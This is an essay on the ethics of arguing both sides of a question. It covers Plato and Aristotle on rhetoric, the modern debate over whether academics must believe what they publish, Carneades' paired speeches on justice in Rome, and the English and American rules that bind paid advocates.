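Plato makes a different argument in *Phaedrus*. Socrates describes a skilled speaker who can make the same action seem just or unjust to the same jurors, as he chooses. Listeners would notice a jump from a thing to its opposite, so the speaker moves in small steps, each to something only slightly different from the last. To choose these steps without being misled himself, he must know how things resemble one another and differ. Socrates concludes that he must know the truth about them, and that a speaker who has only collected popular opinions has no real art of speaking.

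The *Dissoi Logoi* argues similarly that a good pleader must understand justice, because lawsuits are about what is just, and that he will therefore also understand its opposite.

If they were right, skill in arguing both sides would be a sign of knowledge, though not of honesty. But the speaker mainly needs to know which things the jurors will accept as similar. A defender who turns "he took the money" into "he was looking after the money" has to judge whether the jury will accept the new description, and he can do that without knowing whether his client is a thief.

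Plato anticipated this reply. He attributes to Tisias, an early teacher of rhetoric, the view that courts care only about what is plausible. Socrates answers that things seem plausible because they resemble the truth, so whoever knows the truth will be best at finding the resemblance. That works when the audience's opinions roughly follow the truth, but if the audience shares a mistake, an advocate who understands the mistake has the advantage.

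### Refutation as a sport

In *Republic*, Plato considers how argument affects the arguer. Socrates imagines a boy who discovers that the people who raised him are not his parents, then respects them less and begins to listen to flatterers. Socrates thinks people can lose respect for the moral convictions they grew up with in the same way. When someone asks them what "honourable" means and refutes every answer, they come to think that what they called honourable is no more honourable than shameful. They stop following their old convictions and have nothing better to replace them with.

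The young are most at risk because they treat refutation as a game, like puppies that enjoy tearing at whoever comes near. After winning and losing many arguments, they no longer believe anything they believed before. Plato therefore makes future rulers wait until they are thirty to begin dialectic, or philosophical question and answer, and admits only people of steady character.

The danger is believable. Scott Alexander described a similar experience, in which each rebuttal he read convinced him in turn, although he responded by keeping his old beliefs. But Plato doesn't say how often this happens. His remedy, a minimum age of thirty, would also have kept him from learning dialectic from Socrates, who died when Plato was still in his twenties. Socrates attracted young men who enjoyed hearing him refute people and then copied him, and an Athenian jury convicted him of corrupting the young.

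### A law against dishonest advocacy

In his last work, Plato proposed penalties. Plato's *Laws* (translation of 1926) describes Magnesia, an imaginary colony in Crete. Its lawgiver accepts that justice is a fine thing and that pleading for it must be fine too. But a "foul art" has brought pleading into disrepute by promising victory to anyone who pays, whether the case is just or not. People who practise it should give it up or leave. For those who refuse, the law works as follows:

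- Anyone may prosecute a person for trying to reverse the force of just pleas in the judges' minds, for bringing too many lawsuits, or for helping others to do so. In Jowett's translation of Plato's *Laws* the charge includes "dishonest advocacy".
- A court of select judges hears the case. If it convicts, it also decides whether the motive was contentiousness or love of money.
- For contentiousness, the court bans the offender from bringing or assisting lawsuits for a period it chooses. A second conviction means death.
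- For love of money, a foreigner goes into permanent exile, on pain of death if he returns. A citizen dies.

Because the law covers people who help others, it could, unlike the Athenian ban, apply to a speechwriter who never appeared in court. It also leaves honest pleading legal. But it requires the select judges to know which pleas were just. If an advocate has fooled one court, a second court must detect the deception after hearing another pair of speeches, and must also determine his motives.

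Plato's choice of penalties has more to do with his dislike of moneymaking than with protecting the jury, since a man who misleads a jury for the pleasure of winning does as much damage as one who does it for a fee. In the same book, a citizen who goes into retail trade gets a year in prison, and the sentence doubles with each further conviction. Because any resentful opponent could bring a charge that carried the death penalty, the law would probably also frighten honest advocates away from difficult cases, much as the Locrians' noose would have discouraged good laws.

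### Blaming the pupil

Plato has Gorgias reply that if a man learns to box and then beats up his father, the city should punish the man and not drive out his boxing teacher, who taught the skill for proper use. In the same way, Gorgias says, the city should not drive out a teacher of rhetoric whose student misuses the skill.

Socrates answers by asking what happens when a pupil arrives who knows nothing about justice, and Gorgias says he will teach him. Socrates then argues that someone who has learned building is a builder, so someone who has learned justice is just, and a pupil of Gorgias could never misuse rhetoric. Gorgias contradicts himself only if knowing what is just makes a person just, which few people believe. His follower Polus also complains that embarrassment led Gorgias to claim he taught justice. If Gorgias had said that he did not teach it, the boxing comparison would have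 held.

The comparison has a weakness that Socrates does not mention. Unlike the victim of a punch, a juror misled by a speech usually never finds out, so the city is much less likely to punish the pupil. A teacher who advertises that he can make the weaker argument the stronger also has less excuse than one who advertises self-defence. Gorgias shows that a teacher need not share the guilt for each misuse, but a city could accept that and still want rules about how people use the skill.

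### Aristotle's case for arguing opposites

Aristotle similarly argues at the start of *Rhetoric* that people can misuse strength, health, wealth and every other good thing except virtue. He says a speaker should be able to argue opposite sides in order to see how the matter really stands and to answer an opponent who argues unfairly, though he should not actually persuade people of what is wrong. Aristotle adds that some audiences will not learn even from a speaker with exact knowledge, so an expert who refuses to use persuasion may lose to someone who knows less. Gorgias's story about his brother's patients illustrates this.

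In *Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle catalogues thirteen kinds of fallacy, six that depend on wording and seven that do not. One consists of dropping a qualification. For example, someone might argue that because illness is good for doctors and bad for patients, it is both good and bad. Several arguments in the *Dissoi Logoi* work this way. Aristotle says that learning these patterns also helps people who think alone, because someone who is easily fooled by others will probably fool himself. He complains that paid teachers such as Gorgias had only given pupils speeches to memorise, which he compares to promising to teach people how to prevent sore feet and then handing out shoes.

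A catalogue of fallacies does not protect listeners against selective evidence, since an advocate can leave things out without making an error in reasoning. The habit of arguing the other side is more useful, because a listener who tries to build the opposing case has to look for what the speaker left out.

### What Aristotle's confidence depends on

Aristotle was optimistic because he thought that what is true and better is naturally easier to argue for. When the true side loses a case, he says, its own speakers are to blame.

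Aristotle could be right about this and the advantage could still be too small to matter, as it was when the reader learned almost nothing from the skilled advocate's strong case for the reform. His argument needs a much larger advantage and speakers of roughly equal ability, since a bad speaker can lose with the better case.

Aristotle's argument also depends on a good audience. He believes that people have a natural capacity for truth and usually reach it. But in the same chapter he says that arousing a juror's anger or pity is like bending a ruler before using it. He also wants the laws to leave judges as little as possible to decide, so he evidently does not expect truth to win under every procedure.

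Aristotle's confidence that the better argument wins is hardest to defend on moral questions. In *Politics* he argues that some people are slaves by nature, and reports that others think slavery unjust because it rests on force. The others were right, and their argument was already available in Athens, yet slavery lasted there for centuries more. Many of the citizens who needed convincing owned slaves, and slaves had no vote in the Assembly or the courts. Aristotle could reply that the better argument won in the end, but a court or an assembly has to decide much sooner than that.

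### Whether authors must believe what they argue

Modern philosophers have their own version of the quarrel. Readers usually assume that philosophers believe what they argue for under their own names. Yet equally able philosophers disagree about most of the central questions in their subject. Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019), assumes for the sake of argument that this disagreement makes it irrational for philosophers to believe their controversial views, and asks how they could go on defending them.

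Philosophers could defend positions without believing them, as competitive debaters do. Barnett thinks this would lose a kind of sincerity that many philosophers value, because their own thinking would not have led them to the positions they defend. He suggests that they instead hold whichever view seems right to them when they set aside the evidence of who agrees and disagrees. He calls such a view a disagreement-insulated inclination.

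His example is a team of five people solving a yes-or-no logic problem. One member, Vi, is right 90% of the time and the other four are right 75% of the time, independently of one another. Each works alone, and then they vote in turn. If Vi votes first and the next player has reached the opposite answer, that player's answer has only a 25% chance of being right, by Bayes' rule. The player should still vote for it, because the majority is right about 93% of the time if everyone votes for their own answer, compared with 90% if everyone copies Vi.

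A group can therefore benefit when its members defend answers they think are probably wrong. Barnett does not extend this to every decision. If 45 of 50 doctors favour one drug, a doctor in the minority should prescribe the majority's choice to her patients, but she may still research the other drug. Unlike a hired advocate, Barnett's philosopher was not assigned a side, so the fact that he argues for it still gives readers some evidence that it is right.

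Others would drop even this requirement. Beebee argues in *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine* that asserting something in philosophy requires no particular state of belief. Plakias argued in *Publishing Without Belief* (2019) that authors do nothing wrong merely by publishing claims they do not believe, and she defends this position in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust* (2022). She thinks a rule requiring belief would reward overconfident people. Her example is Rayna, a conscientious but insecure graduate who publishes a correct argument that she can't bring herself to trust. Plakias also imagines a reviewer who recommends a paper and then learns that its author has just published the opposite view. She says the reviewer should be surprised but should not change the verdict.

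Buckwalter (2023), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, defends the rule. He argues that people do not choose their beliefs at will and that beliefs respond to evidence, so an author's belief is at least slight evidence that a claim is true. Doubters like Rayna can still publish under the rule by making a narrower claim that they do believe. Someone who can answer an objection to a theory, for example, can say so without endorsing the theory. The *Dissoi Logoi* does this when it rejects the proofs about teaching wisdom. Buckwalter also worries about trust, because readers cannot check everything a researcher did and would have less reason to rely on journals that tolerated hoaxes.

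Plakias replies that cautious papers attract less attention, and that people who distrust their own judgment cannot easily work out how cautious to be. She also questions how much an author's belief counts as evidence. People who must defend a position tend to become more convinced of it and worse at seeing its flaws, so an author's belief may result from writing the paper.

Plakias's critic Will Fleisher proposes a compromise. Authors may put forward claims they do not believe to start a debate, but they must believe claims that readers will take on trust, such as those in an encyclopedia's summary of other people's work. Plakias objects that an expert may dispute the same sentence that a student takes on trust. That makes the line hard to draw, but Fleisher's concern is sound, because an argument can persuade on its merits only if the reader can assess them.

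Another critic, Sarıhan, points out that authors who do not believe their own conclusion usually have a reason, and that leaving it out withholds evidence from the reader. This is the most serious objection, because it concerns selective evidence. But requiring belief would not remove the problem, since sincere authors also leave out awkward points, or no longer notice them. Requiring authors to state the strongest doubts they know of, whatever they believe, would help more. Plakias's reviewer can reasonably stand by the verdict on the first paper, but a reader who wants to know whether its conclusion is true should also read the second, where the author may well have put the missing considerations.

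## Carneades in Rome: speeches for and against justice

In 155 BC the philosopher Carneades visited Rome and, according to later writers, praised justice in a speech one day and argued against it the next. He resembles Plakias's imaginary author, who publishes one view and then its opposite. A language model does something similar when it writes moral arguments for opposite conclusions. The visit certainly took place, but some scholars doubt that Carneades gave the two speeches.

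### An embassy of philosophers

Athens had sacked the town of Oropos. The Oropians sued, the Athenians failed to appear, and judges from the Greek city of Sicyon fined them five hundred talents. Athens then sent three philosophers as advocates to ask the Roman Senate to cancel the fine. Carneades led the Academy, Plato's school, which had become sceptical about whether anyone could know anything. Diogenes was a Stoic, and Critolaus belonged to Aristotle's school. Kotarcic (2024), in *Carneades' Role in Cicero's Conceptualisation of Justice*, writes that the Athenians got the fine considerably reduced and never paid even the smaller sum.

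Carneades drew large crowds. Plutarch's *Life of Cato the Elder* describes young Romans giving up their other pleasures to hear him. The story of the two speeches comes mainly from *The Divine Institutes*, a Christian work by Lactantius from the early fourth century AD. Lactantius says that on the first day Carneades collected the arguments that Plato, Aristotle and others had made for justice, and that on the second he overthrew them. Lactantius thought this was an orator's exercise and beneath a philosopher, whose opinions ought to be settled.

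Carneades wrote nothing. The fullest version of his case against justice is in *On the Republic* (Cicero, 1928), a dialogue Cicero wrote about a century after the embassy. Philus, a former consul, reluctantly agrees to repeat what Carneades said, and his friend Laelius answers him. Much of the text is lost, but Lactantius summarises some of the missing parts.

### The case against justice

Philus begins with the variety of customs. If justice existed by nature, he argues, everyone would agree about it, as they do about what is hot or cold, bitter or sweet. But the Greeks built temples for their gods, while Xerxes of Persia supposedly burned the temples of Athens because he thought it wicked to shut gods inside walls. Cretans considered piracy honourable, and Carthaginians thought human sacrifice pious. Rome kept changing its own rules. The Voconian law, passed about 169 BC, limited what women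 could inherit, and Philus complains that it would allow one rich man's only daughter a hundred million sesterces but Philus's own daughter less than three million.

Philus anticipates the reply that laws vary but good people follow real justice, which means giving everyone their due. He asks what people owe to animals, since Pythagoras and Empedocles, both serious thinkers, thought it a crime to harm them.

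Disagreement alone proves little, because people have also disagreed about the shape of the earth, and some of them were wrong. But Philus's examples make natural justice harder to defend, because its defender has to explain how anyone can tell which customs are mistaken.

The argument about empire was bolder to make in Rome. According to Lactantius, Carneades said that if the Romans wanted to be just, they would have to return what they had taken and go back to living in cottages. Philus adds that Roman monuments praise generals for extending the empire, which they could only do by taking other people's land. He also seems to have told the story of Alexander the Great asking a pirate what wickedness drove him to harass the sea with his one ship. The pirate answered that it was the same wickedness that drove Alexander to harass the whole world.

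Carneades claimed that either there is no justice or, if there is, it is the greatest folly, because just people harm themselves to benefit others. The argument that Rome owed something back falls under the second possibility, since Rome could hardly owe anything unless conquest had violated some real justice. Defence lawyers argue the same way when they say that their client was not there and that, if he was, he acted in self-defence.

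Carneades supported the charge that justice is folly with cases from private life. A man selling a house knows that it is infected. If he tells the buyer, he is honest but loses money, and if he keeps quiet, he is shrewd but wicked. In the next cases, lives are at risk. After a shipwreck, a strong man finds a weaker one holding a plank that can support only one of them, and there are no witnesses. If he takes the plank, he is wise but unjust, and if he leaves it and drowns, he is just but foolish. Carneades made the same argument about a soldier fleeing a lost battle who could save himself by pulling a wounded man off his horse.

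In these cases, Carneades counts a choice as wise when it serves the chooser's own interests, so a listener who thinks wisdom includes caring about others can reject his conclusion. But that listener still has to admit that a person can lose everything by being just and get no reward, which Plato had tried hard to deny.

### Laelius's answer

Only fragments of Laelius's reply survive, several because Christian writers quoted them. In the most famous, Laelius says that true law is right reason in agreement with nature. It is the same in Rome and Athens, now and in the future, and neither the Senate nor the people can release anyone from it. If he is right, the variety of human laws does not count against natural justice, since a bad law is a failure to follow the true one. But Laelius also says that nobody needs an outside interpreter of this law, which does not help two people who reason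 their way to different conclusions.

Laelius answers the charge of folly by saying that anyone who breaks the true law is running away from himself and denying his own nature, and so suffers the worst of penalties even if he escapes ordinary punishment. Lactantius complains that Laelius never dealt with the plank and the other hard cases. Lactantius knew far more of the speech than anyone does today, but he also wanted to show that nobody could defend justice properly without Christianity.

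Lactantius then tries to answer the plank example himself. He first says that a just man would have no reason to go to sea, and that God would protect him if he did, but both replies avoid the question. His better answer accepts Carneades' point that the just man would drown, but denies that this is foolish. He says it is no more foolish than risking one's life for a friend, which everyone admires.

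Laelius says that states should go to war only in defence or to avenge a wrong, and that Rome gained its power by defending its allies. He warns that if Rome starts to rule by force, its subjects will obey only out of fear and the state may not last. He also argues that some people are better off ruled by others, as the body is better off ruled by the mind. So Laelius, speaking for justice, defends conquest and some kinds of slavery, while Philus, speaking against it, asks why a woman should not have money of her own. Anyone who accepted either speech whole would accept some bad moral views along with the good ones.

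### What two strong speeches can teach

In the earlier example, a strong case from a skilled advocate multiplied the odds on the conclusion by about 1.06. An equally strong case from an equally skilled opponent divides them by the same factor, so the two cancel out. A listener who was 80% confident that justice is worth the sacrifices it requires should still be 80% confident after hearing both speeches, rather than moving to 50%.

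A listener who had assumed that nobody could make a good case against justice has still learned that someone can, and should be less confident in justice if they believed in it partly because of that assumption. The plank case depends on whether wisdom means self-interest, so the listener can think about that instead of asking which speech sounded better.

A difference in quality between two opposed speeches is more likely to come from the arguments when one person gives both, because two advocates may differ in skill. This assumes that the speaker tried equally hard both times, and Carneades may not have. Lactantius believed that Carneades set out the case for justice only in order to refute it. Readers of a language model's two opposed essays have the same reason to wonder whether it argued each side as well as it could.

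### Cato: send them home

Cato, an elderly former censor, wanted the envoys gone. According to Pliny, he said it was hard to tell where the truth lay when Carneades was speaking. In Plutarch's account, he told the Senate that such persuasive men could easily get whatever they wanted. He urged the senators to vote one way or the other, so that the envoys could go back to teaching Greek boys and young Romans could listen to their own laws and magistrates. Pliny counts Cato himself among Rome's outstanding orators and says he faced more lawsuits than anyone else and was always acquitted.

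Sending clever speakers away protects beliefs that people are right to hold but cannot yet defend. A young Roman could be right that honesty matters and still lose the argument to Carneades. Plato had a similar concern when he kept dialectic from people under thirty.

Sending such speakers away removes good criticism along with the bad. Rome's conquests and inheritance laws deserved debate. Cato didn't try to separate good criticism from bad, since by Plutarch's account he despised all philosophy. He told his son that Greek literature would destroy Rome, and he distrusted Greek doctors so much that he treated his household from his own book of remedies. Scott Alexander was deciding only for himself when he refused to let clever arguments move him, but Cato was deciding what other people could hear.

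The policy of sending philosophers away also failed. Mas (2020) notes in *The Embassy of 155 B.C.* that the Senate had expelled philosophers and teachers of rhetoric not long before the embassy arrived. Cato's great-grandson later brought two Greeks home from his travels.

### Carneades: act on what survives testing

Protagoras had taught that there are two opposed arguments on every matter, and the sceptical Academy turned this into a method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* reconstructs the long dispute with the Stoics in which Carneades developed his own response to such conflicts. The Stoics held that some impressions are so clear that they could not be false, and that a wise person accepts only these. The Academics answered that a false impression can be indistinguishable from a true one, as when someone mistakes a man for his identical twin. If so, a wise person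 should withhold assent from everything. The Stoics objected that such a person could never act.

Carneades replied that people can act on impressions that seem convincing and survive testing. They can check whether an impression fits their other impressions and whether the circumstances make it suspect. How much they check should depend on how much time they have and how much is at stake, and no number of checks rules out error. Someone who thinks he sees a friend across a square can walk closer, allow for poor light, and remember whether the friend has a twin.

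The check on circumstances is also useful for speeches. An argument that seemed convincing when a brilliant speaker delivered it to an excited crowd is worth reconsidering at home the next morning. This habit keeps a listener from siding with whoever spoke last, while still allowing him to act.

But checking a new argument against one's other beliefs favours whatever one's society already thinks. A Roman slave owner who tested an argument against slavery this way would have found that it clashed with much of what he believed. Withholding assent also doesn't help a jury that has to give a verdict.

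Arguing both sides also left Carneades's pupils unsure what he thought. Sometimes he argued that a wise person never assents to anything, and at other times that a wise person may form opinions while admitting that they could be wrong. Clitomachus, who later led the school, thought the first was Carneades's real view, but others disagreed.

### Cicero: argue both sides among friends

Cicero belonged to the same school and kept its method, but in *On the Republic* he added precautions. Laelius assures Philus that nobody will think he approves of injustice, since his friends know that he is honest and that he argues the other side because he finds this the easiest way to reach the truth. Everyone present also knows that the group gave Philus his side, much as debaters today know that theirs were drawn by lot. Philus compares himself to men who cover themselves in mud to look for gold. Cicero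 also includes Cato's worry, through Laelius, who says that young Romans should not listen to a man who argues like this, whether or not he believes what he says.

Cicero also reversed the order, so that the defence of justice comes last. Kotarcic agrees with scholars who think Cicero did this to make sure justice won, because people remember the second speech better. Kotarcic adds that Cicero was copying a trial, where the prosecution speaks first. This order makes the dialogue safer for readers but weaker as an inquiry, because Cicero had chosen the winner in advance. He was more even-handed in *On Ends*, where he presents and criticises several theories of ethics, and scholars still disagree about which he accepted.

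Cicero also recommended the method as training. Kotarcic's *Cicero Carneadeus* (2024) cites his view that a complete orator should be able to argue both sides of a question, or argue against any claim, as Carneades did. An orator trained this way has already met the main objections to his own position, but he is also a more effective advocate for a bad cause. Cicero wrote in his first book that eloquence without wisdom usually does a state great harm, and practice in arguing both sides does not make anyone wise. When he was laying the foundations for a legal code in *On the Laws*, he took a position closer to Cato's than to Carneades' and asked the sceptical Academy to keep quiet, because it would damage what he had built.

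### Did the speeches take place?

Historians agree that the embassy took place and included Carneades. The evidence for the paired speeches is much weaker. According to Kotarcic, Cicero alludes to the speeches, but the only ancient writers who report them are Lactantius and Quintilian, who lived more than two centuries after the embassy. Cicero knew little about the visit. About six years after writing the debate between Philus and Laelius, he wrote to his friend Atticus to ask what business had brought Carneades to Rome.

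Only Pliny and Plutarch report Cato's reaction, and neither mentions a speech about justice. Lactantius puts Cato in the audience but doesn't say how he reacted. So the familiar story, in which Carneades argues for justice and then against it, and Cato is so alarmed that he wants him sent home, combines separate reports.

Some scholars doubt the traditional account. *The Embassy of the Three Philosophers to Rome in 155 BC* (Powell, 2013) argues that the speech Cicero assigned to Philus is fiction, modelled on Plato's *Republic*. The text supports this reading. Philus takes from Plato the question of whether anyone would rather be a just man whom everyone thinks wicked than a wicked man whom everyone admires. He also discusses a treaty dispute from his own consulship in 136 BC, nineteen years after the embassy. *Plato, Carneades, and Cicero's Philus* (Hahm, 1999) says only that Philus claims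 Carneades as his model.

Cicero clearly did not copy down a speech by Carneades, but that does not show that Carneades never gave one. His school regularly argued both sides of a question, so it would not be surprising if he did the same in Rome, though no surviving witness from the time says he did.

If Carneades did not give the speeches, Cicero wrote both, and they still show one author arguing for and against justice. But we would lose the evidence about the audience. Even if the traditional story is true, none of these writers mentions any Roman changing his mind about justice.

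## Barristers and trial lawyers: the rules that bind a paid advocate

Rome, like Athens, tried to keep money out of advocacy. A law of 204 BC banned gifts to advocates, but advocates kept taking them, and in AD 47 the emperor Claudius capped their fees instead. English and American lawyers may now charge for arguing a case they do not believe in. In return, they must follow rules about what they tell the court, and they can lose their licence for breaking them.

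### How paid advocacy became respectable

English law punished advocates for dishonesty long before it gave everyone the right to an advocate. The Statute of Westminster of 1275 set a penalty of a year and a day in prison for any professional pleader who deceived the king's court, and barred him from pleading there again. But Smith writes in *Zealous Advocates* that the criminal defence lawyer appeared surprisingly late. Until the 1730s, judges generally made people accused of serious crimes answer the evidence themselves, and Parliament did not let their lawyers address the jury until 1836.

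The American colonies began with something close to the Athenian ban. In 1641 Massachusetts let a litigant have someone else plead for him, provided he paid nothing. By 1791 the Sixth Amendment guaranteed people accused of federal crimes the assistance of a lawyer.

Samuel Johnson gave the best-known defence of the paid advocate in a conversation with his biographer James Boswell, a lawyer. DNA-View's *Boswell on Johnson on Lawyering* reproduces the exchange. Johnson thought a lawyer could practise without damaging his honesty if he stated facts fairly and told the judge no lies. When Boswell asked about supporting a cause that one knows to be bad, Johnson replied that the advocate does not know whether it is good or bad "till the judge determines it". He added that an argument that fails to convince the advocate may convince the judge, in which case the advocate was wrong.

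Boswell also worried about advocates feigning warmth. Johnson answered that everybody knows an advocate is paid to feign it, so he deceives nobody. He added that an advocate stops pretending when he leaves court, just as a professional tumbler stops walking on his hands after a performance.

The answer about warmth holds for advocates who appear openly, but not for the hidden speechwriters of Athens. The answer about bad causes works only when the advocate is unsure whether the cause is bad. A lawyer who has heard one side of a dispute should be slow to prejudge it, but sometimes the lawyer knows the cause is bad because the client has admitted it.

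### The trial of Courvoisier

On 6 May 1840 a housemaid in London found her employer, Lord William Russell, in bed with his throat cut. Someone had faked a burglary from inside the house, and the police suspected Russell's Swiss valet, François Courvoisier. According to George Mason University's *The Courvoisier Case*, their evidence was all circumstantial, and some of it looked planted. Bloody clothes turned up in his trunk after a first search had found nothing, and there was a £400 reward. His barrister, Charles Phillips, exploited the police's blunders so well that for much of the trial he seemed likely to win.

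Then a hotel keeper came forward with valuables that Courvoisier had stolen from Russell and left with her. According to Phillips, Courvoisier privately admitted the murder to him, refused to plead guilty, and said he expected Phillips to defend him to the utmost. The historian Yseult Bridges says Courvoisier admitted only the theft.

Phillips wanted to give up the case. He consulted Baron Parke, a judge sitting beside the chief justice at the trial, and Parke told him he had to continue and use "all fair arguments arising on the evidence". Under today's English rules, Phillips could not have consulted Parke in this way, because a barrister may not reveal a client's confession to the court without the client's consent.

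In his closing speech, Phillips drew attention to the housemaid, Sarah Manser, who had suggested going to see where Russell was when she found the house in disorder. He asked the jury why she should have suspected that anything had happened to Russell when the other servants were safe. The jury convicted Courvoisier anyway, and he was hanged in front of about forty thousand people.

The *Examiner*, a weekly paper, later accused Phillips of trying to throw suspicion on innocent servants when he knew his client, Courvoisier, was guilty. Critics also said he had called on God to witness his belief in Courvoisier's innocence, but Phillips denied having done so. In December 1849 *The Spectator* remarked that one could make much the same charge against the bar in general.

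Phillips had a respectable defence on the first charge, which The Spectator set out in February 1850, drawing on an article in the *Law Review*. He had told the jury that he did not mean to accuse any of the female servants. The prosecutor had treated Courvoisier's agitation as a sign of guilt, and Phillips was pointing out that the women had been agitated too. Manser had also given the coroner a somewhat different account. Phillips could not prove this without giving the prosecution another speech, so he tried to show that she had been too confused to remember accurately. The chief justice discussed this part of the defence in detail when he summed up and apparently heard no accusation in it.

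*The Spectator* accepted that Phillips had not meant to accuse anyone. It also thought an advocate could properly stop a jury from convicting on insufficient evidence, and that Phillips had been right to attack evidence that a policeman had probably manufactured. But it criticized him for also arguing as if Courvoisier were innocent when he knew he was guilty.

The Bar Standards Board's *Part 2*, the code of conduct for barristers in England and Wales, sets out what a barrister may do when a client confesses but pleads not guilty. The barrister may test the prosecution's witnesses and tell the jury that the prosecution has not proved its case, but may not suggest that someone else committed the crime, put forward an alibi, or call witnesses to show that the client is innocent. Australian solicitors have nearly the same rule, according to the Queensland Law Society's *What do I do if my client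 confesses guilt to me*.

By this standard Phillips was entitled to attack the bloody clothes and Manser's memory. His question about why she had feared for Russell is borderline, because jurors could easily have taken it as a hint that she knew about the murder in advance. Murder carried the death penalty, so the hint could have endangered an innocent woman. The bloody clothes show why even a guilty defendant should have a lawyer, since police who get away with planting evidence on him may do the same to someone innocent.

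### Arguing and testifying

Barristers may argue a case they think is false, but their code forbids them to give the court their own view of the facts or the law unless the court asks for it or the law requires it. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, similarly forbid a lawyer at trial to state a personal opinion about the justness of a cause, the credibility of a witness, or the guilt or innocence of an accused person (Rule 3.4).

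A lawyer who told the jury "I have known this man for ten years and I believe him" would be giving evidence without taking an oath or facing cross-examination. Jurors might also compare the two lawyers' reputations instead of the two cases. If the rules allowed lawyers to vouch for their clients, jurors would notice when a lawyer didn't. Honest lawyers' silence would then harm every client they doubted, while dishonest lawyers would vouch for everyone. A complete ban prevents this because jurors can't infer anything from a lawyer's silence about what they believe.

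This is why lawyers say "I submit that" or "the evidence shows", while witnesses say "I saw". Jurors can examine an argument for themselves, whoever makes it, but to learn what a witness saw they have to rely on the witness's honesty and memory. Courts use oaths, cross-examination and the threat of prosecution for perjury to make that reliance safer.

Several rules keep lawyers from turning their arguments into testimony. English barristers should not act in a case where they are likely to be an important witness. They may not coach witnesses, and a statement they draft for a witness must contain only what they reasonably believe the witness would say in person. In May 2026 the Bar Standards Board added guidance on expert witnesses, which its *Current version of the BSB Handbook* (2026) summarises. Barristers must make sure that experts understand their duty to help the court, and must not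 interfere with the experts' independence.

Under the code, barristers' own disbelief is also no reason to hold back a client's case, because "it is not for you to decide" whether to believe the client. This professional rule matches Johnson's answer. But a good advocate can still sound convinced, and no rule about opinions can prevent jurors from mistaking confidence for sincerity.

### What a lawyer may leave out

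Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court, and the code defines recklessness as not caring whether something is true. The duty lasts until the case ends, so a barrister who misled the court by accident and later realises it must correct the mistake. But barristers must also keep their clients' secrets, and the code explains how to do both:

| What the barrister knows | What the barrister may do | What the barrister may not do |
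|---|---|---|
| The client has confessed but pleads not guilty | Argue that the prosecution has not proved guilt | Blame someone else or offer an alibi |
| The client has past convictions that the prosecution has missed | Say nothing about them, unless they trigger a mandatory sentence | Claim that the client has a good record |
| The client is hiding a document that the law requires them to disclose | Withdraw from the case | Continue, or reveal the document |
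| An earlier court decision counts against the client | Argue that it was wrong or does not apply | Leave it out |

The rules therefore let barristers be quite selective with evidence. A barrister who knows of a client's past conviction can leave it out and still emphasize the client's steady job, as long as this doesn't lead the court to believe the client has no convictions. The judge may then think better of the client than the full facts would support.

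Lawyers have much less freedom to be selective about the law. English barristers must tell the court about relevant decisions and legislation even when they damage the client's case. Under Model Rule 3.3, American lawyers must disclose legal authority only if it comes from the controlling jurisdiction, is directly adverse to their client's position, and has not been mentioned by the other side.

There are good reasons to treat law and facts differently. If clients expected their lawyers to reveal damaging facts, they would hide those facts, and their lawyers could not advise them properly or talk them out of hopeless cases. Legal decisions are already public, so disclosing one betrays no confidence. An error of law can also affect later cases, because other courts may follow the decision, whereas a mistake about one defendant's record mostly affects that defendant's case.

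English and American lawyers follow different rules when a client lies in the witness box. An English barrister whose client will not let them correct the false evidence must stop acting for the client but keep the lie secret. Model Rule 3.3 requires an American lawyer to remedy the false evidence, if necessary by telling the court. The American rule protects the judge or jury better in that case, but it gives clients a reason to tell their lawyers less.

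Both systems call for more candour when the other side is less able to answer. Under the English code, disclosing adverse law is particularly important when the opponent has no lawyer. At a hearing with only one side present, such as an urgent request for an injunction, Model Rule 3.3 requires the lawyer to tell the judge all material facts, including unfavourable ones. So a lawyer's freedom to leave facts out depends on having an opponent who can supply them.

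Lawyers must also refuse to make some arguments. A barrister may not draft a document containing a point that they do not consider "properly arguable". Model Rule 3.1 bans frivolous claims, but it allows a good-faith argument for changing the law and lets a defence lawyer make the prosecution prove every element of a crime. A lawyer's argument therefore carries a small endorsement, because the judge can infer that someone with legal training thinks the point is worth hearing, though not necessarily that it is right.

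### Taking cases they dislike

If lawyers could choose their clients freely, their choices would reveal what they believed. Suppose, for illustration, that a respected barrister agreed to defend 90% of the innocent people who asked and 30% of the guilty ones. A juror who initially saw a 50% chance that a defendant was innocent should raise that to 75% on seeing this barrister defend them. If the juror instead learned that the barrister had turned the defendant down, the chance should fall to 12.5%, which would badly damage the defendant's case before anyone gave evidence.

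Thomas Erskine made this argument in 1792, when he defended Thomas Paine against a charge of seditious libel over *Rights of Man*. Erskine said that an advocate who refuses a client because of his own opinion of the charge is judging the case before the trial, and that his reputation then counts against the accused. Erskine lost the case and was dismissed as attorney-general to the Prince of Wales for taking it.

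English barristers now work under the cab-rank rule, named after the taxi driver who must take the next passenger. A self-employed barrister who receives suitable instructions from a solicitor or other professional client must accept them, whatever the barrister thinks of the client's character, cause or guilt. A juror can therefore infer nothing from seeing a famous barrister represent an accused terrorist. In a judgment that *Professional Conduct* quotes, Lord Denning said that a barrister must defend any man, however great a rascal, provided that he gets a proper fee. Denning added that the barrister is not the client's mouthpiece and owes his first duty to the court.

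Barristers and academics disagree about how much the rule achieves. It has many exceptions, including an inadequate fee, a full diary and a lack of relevant experience. It also doesn't cover foreign work, and in Counsel's *the cab rank rule ethical choices*, two defenders of the rule urge barristers to think hard before acting for oppressive regimes abroad. In 2013 the law professors John Flood and Morten Hviid reviewed the rule for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers. They found no evidence that it worked, according to Counsel's *cab rank rule "not significant"*. Sydney Kentridge, a leading barrister, replied that their conclusions rested on selective quotation and little or no evidence. Three other barristers warned that without the rule, people accused of rape or terrorism could struggle to find lawyers, according to Counsel's *cab rank counter papers*.

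The argument returned in 2023, when a group of barristers and other lawyers signed a Declaration of Conscience, promising not to prosecute climate protesters or work on fossil fuel projects. Some of the barristers reported themselves to the Bar Standards Board, which took no action. The Legal Services Board then concluded that the cab-rank rule seemed fairly easy to avoid, according to Legal Futures' *"Relatively straightforward" for barristers to avoid cab-rank rule*. Legal Futures' *Bar Council* reports that the chair of the Bar Council, which represents barristers, found it "hard to fathom" why the Legal Services Board would oppose a rule that gives clients more choice.

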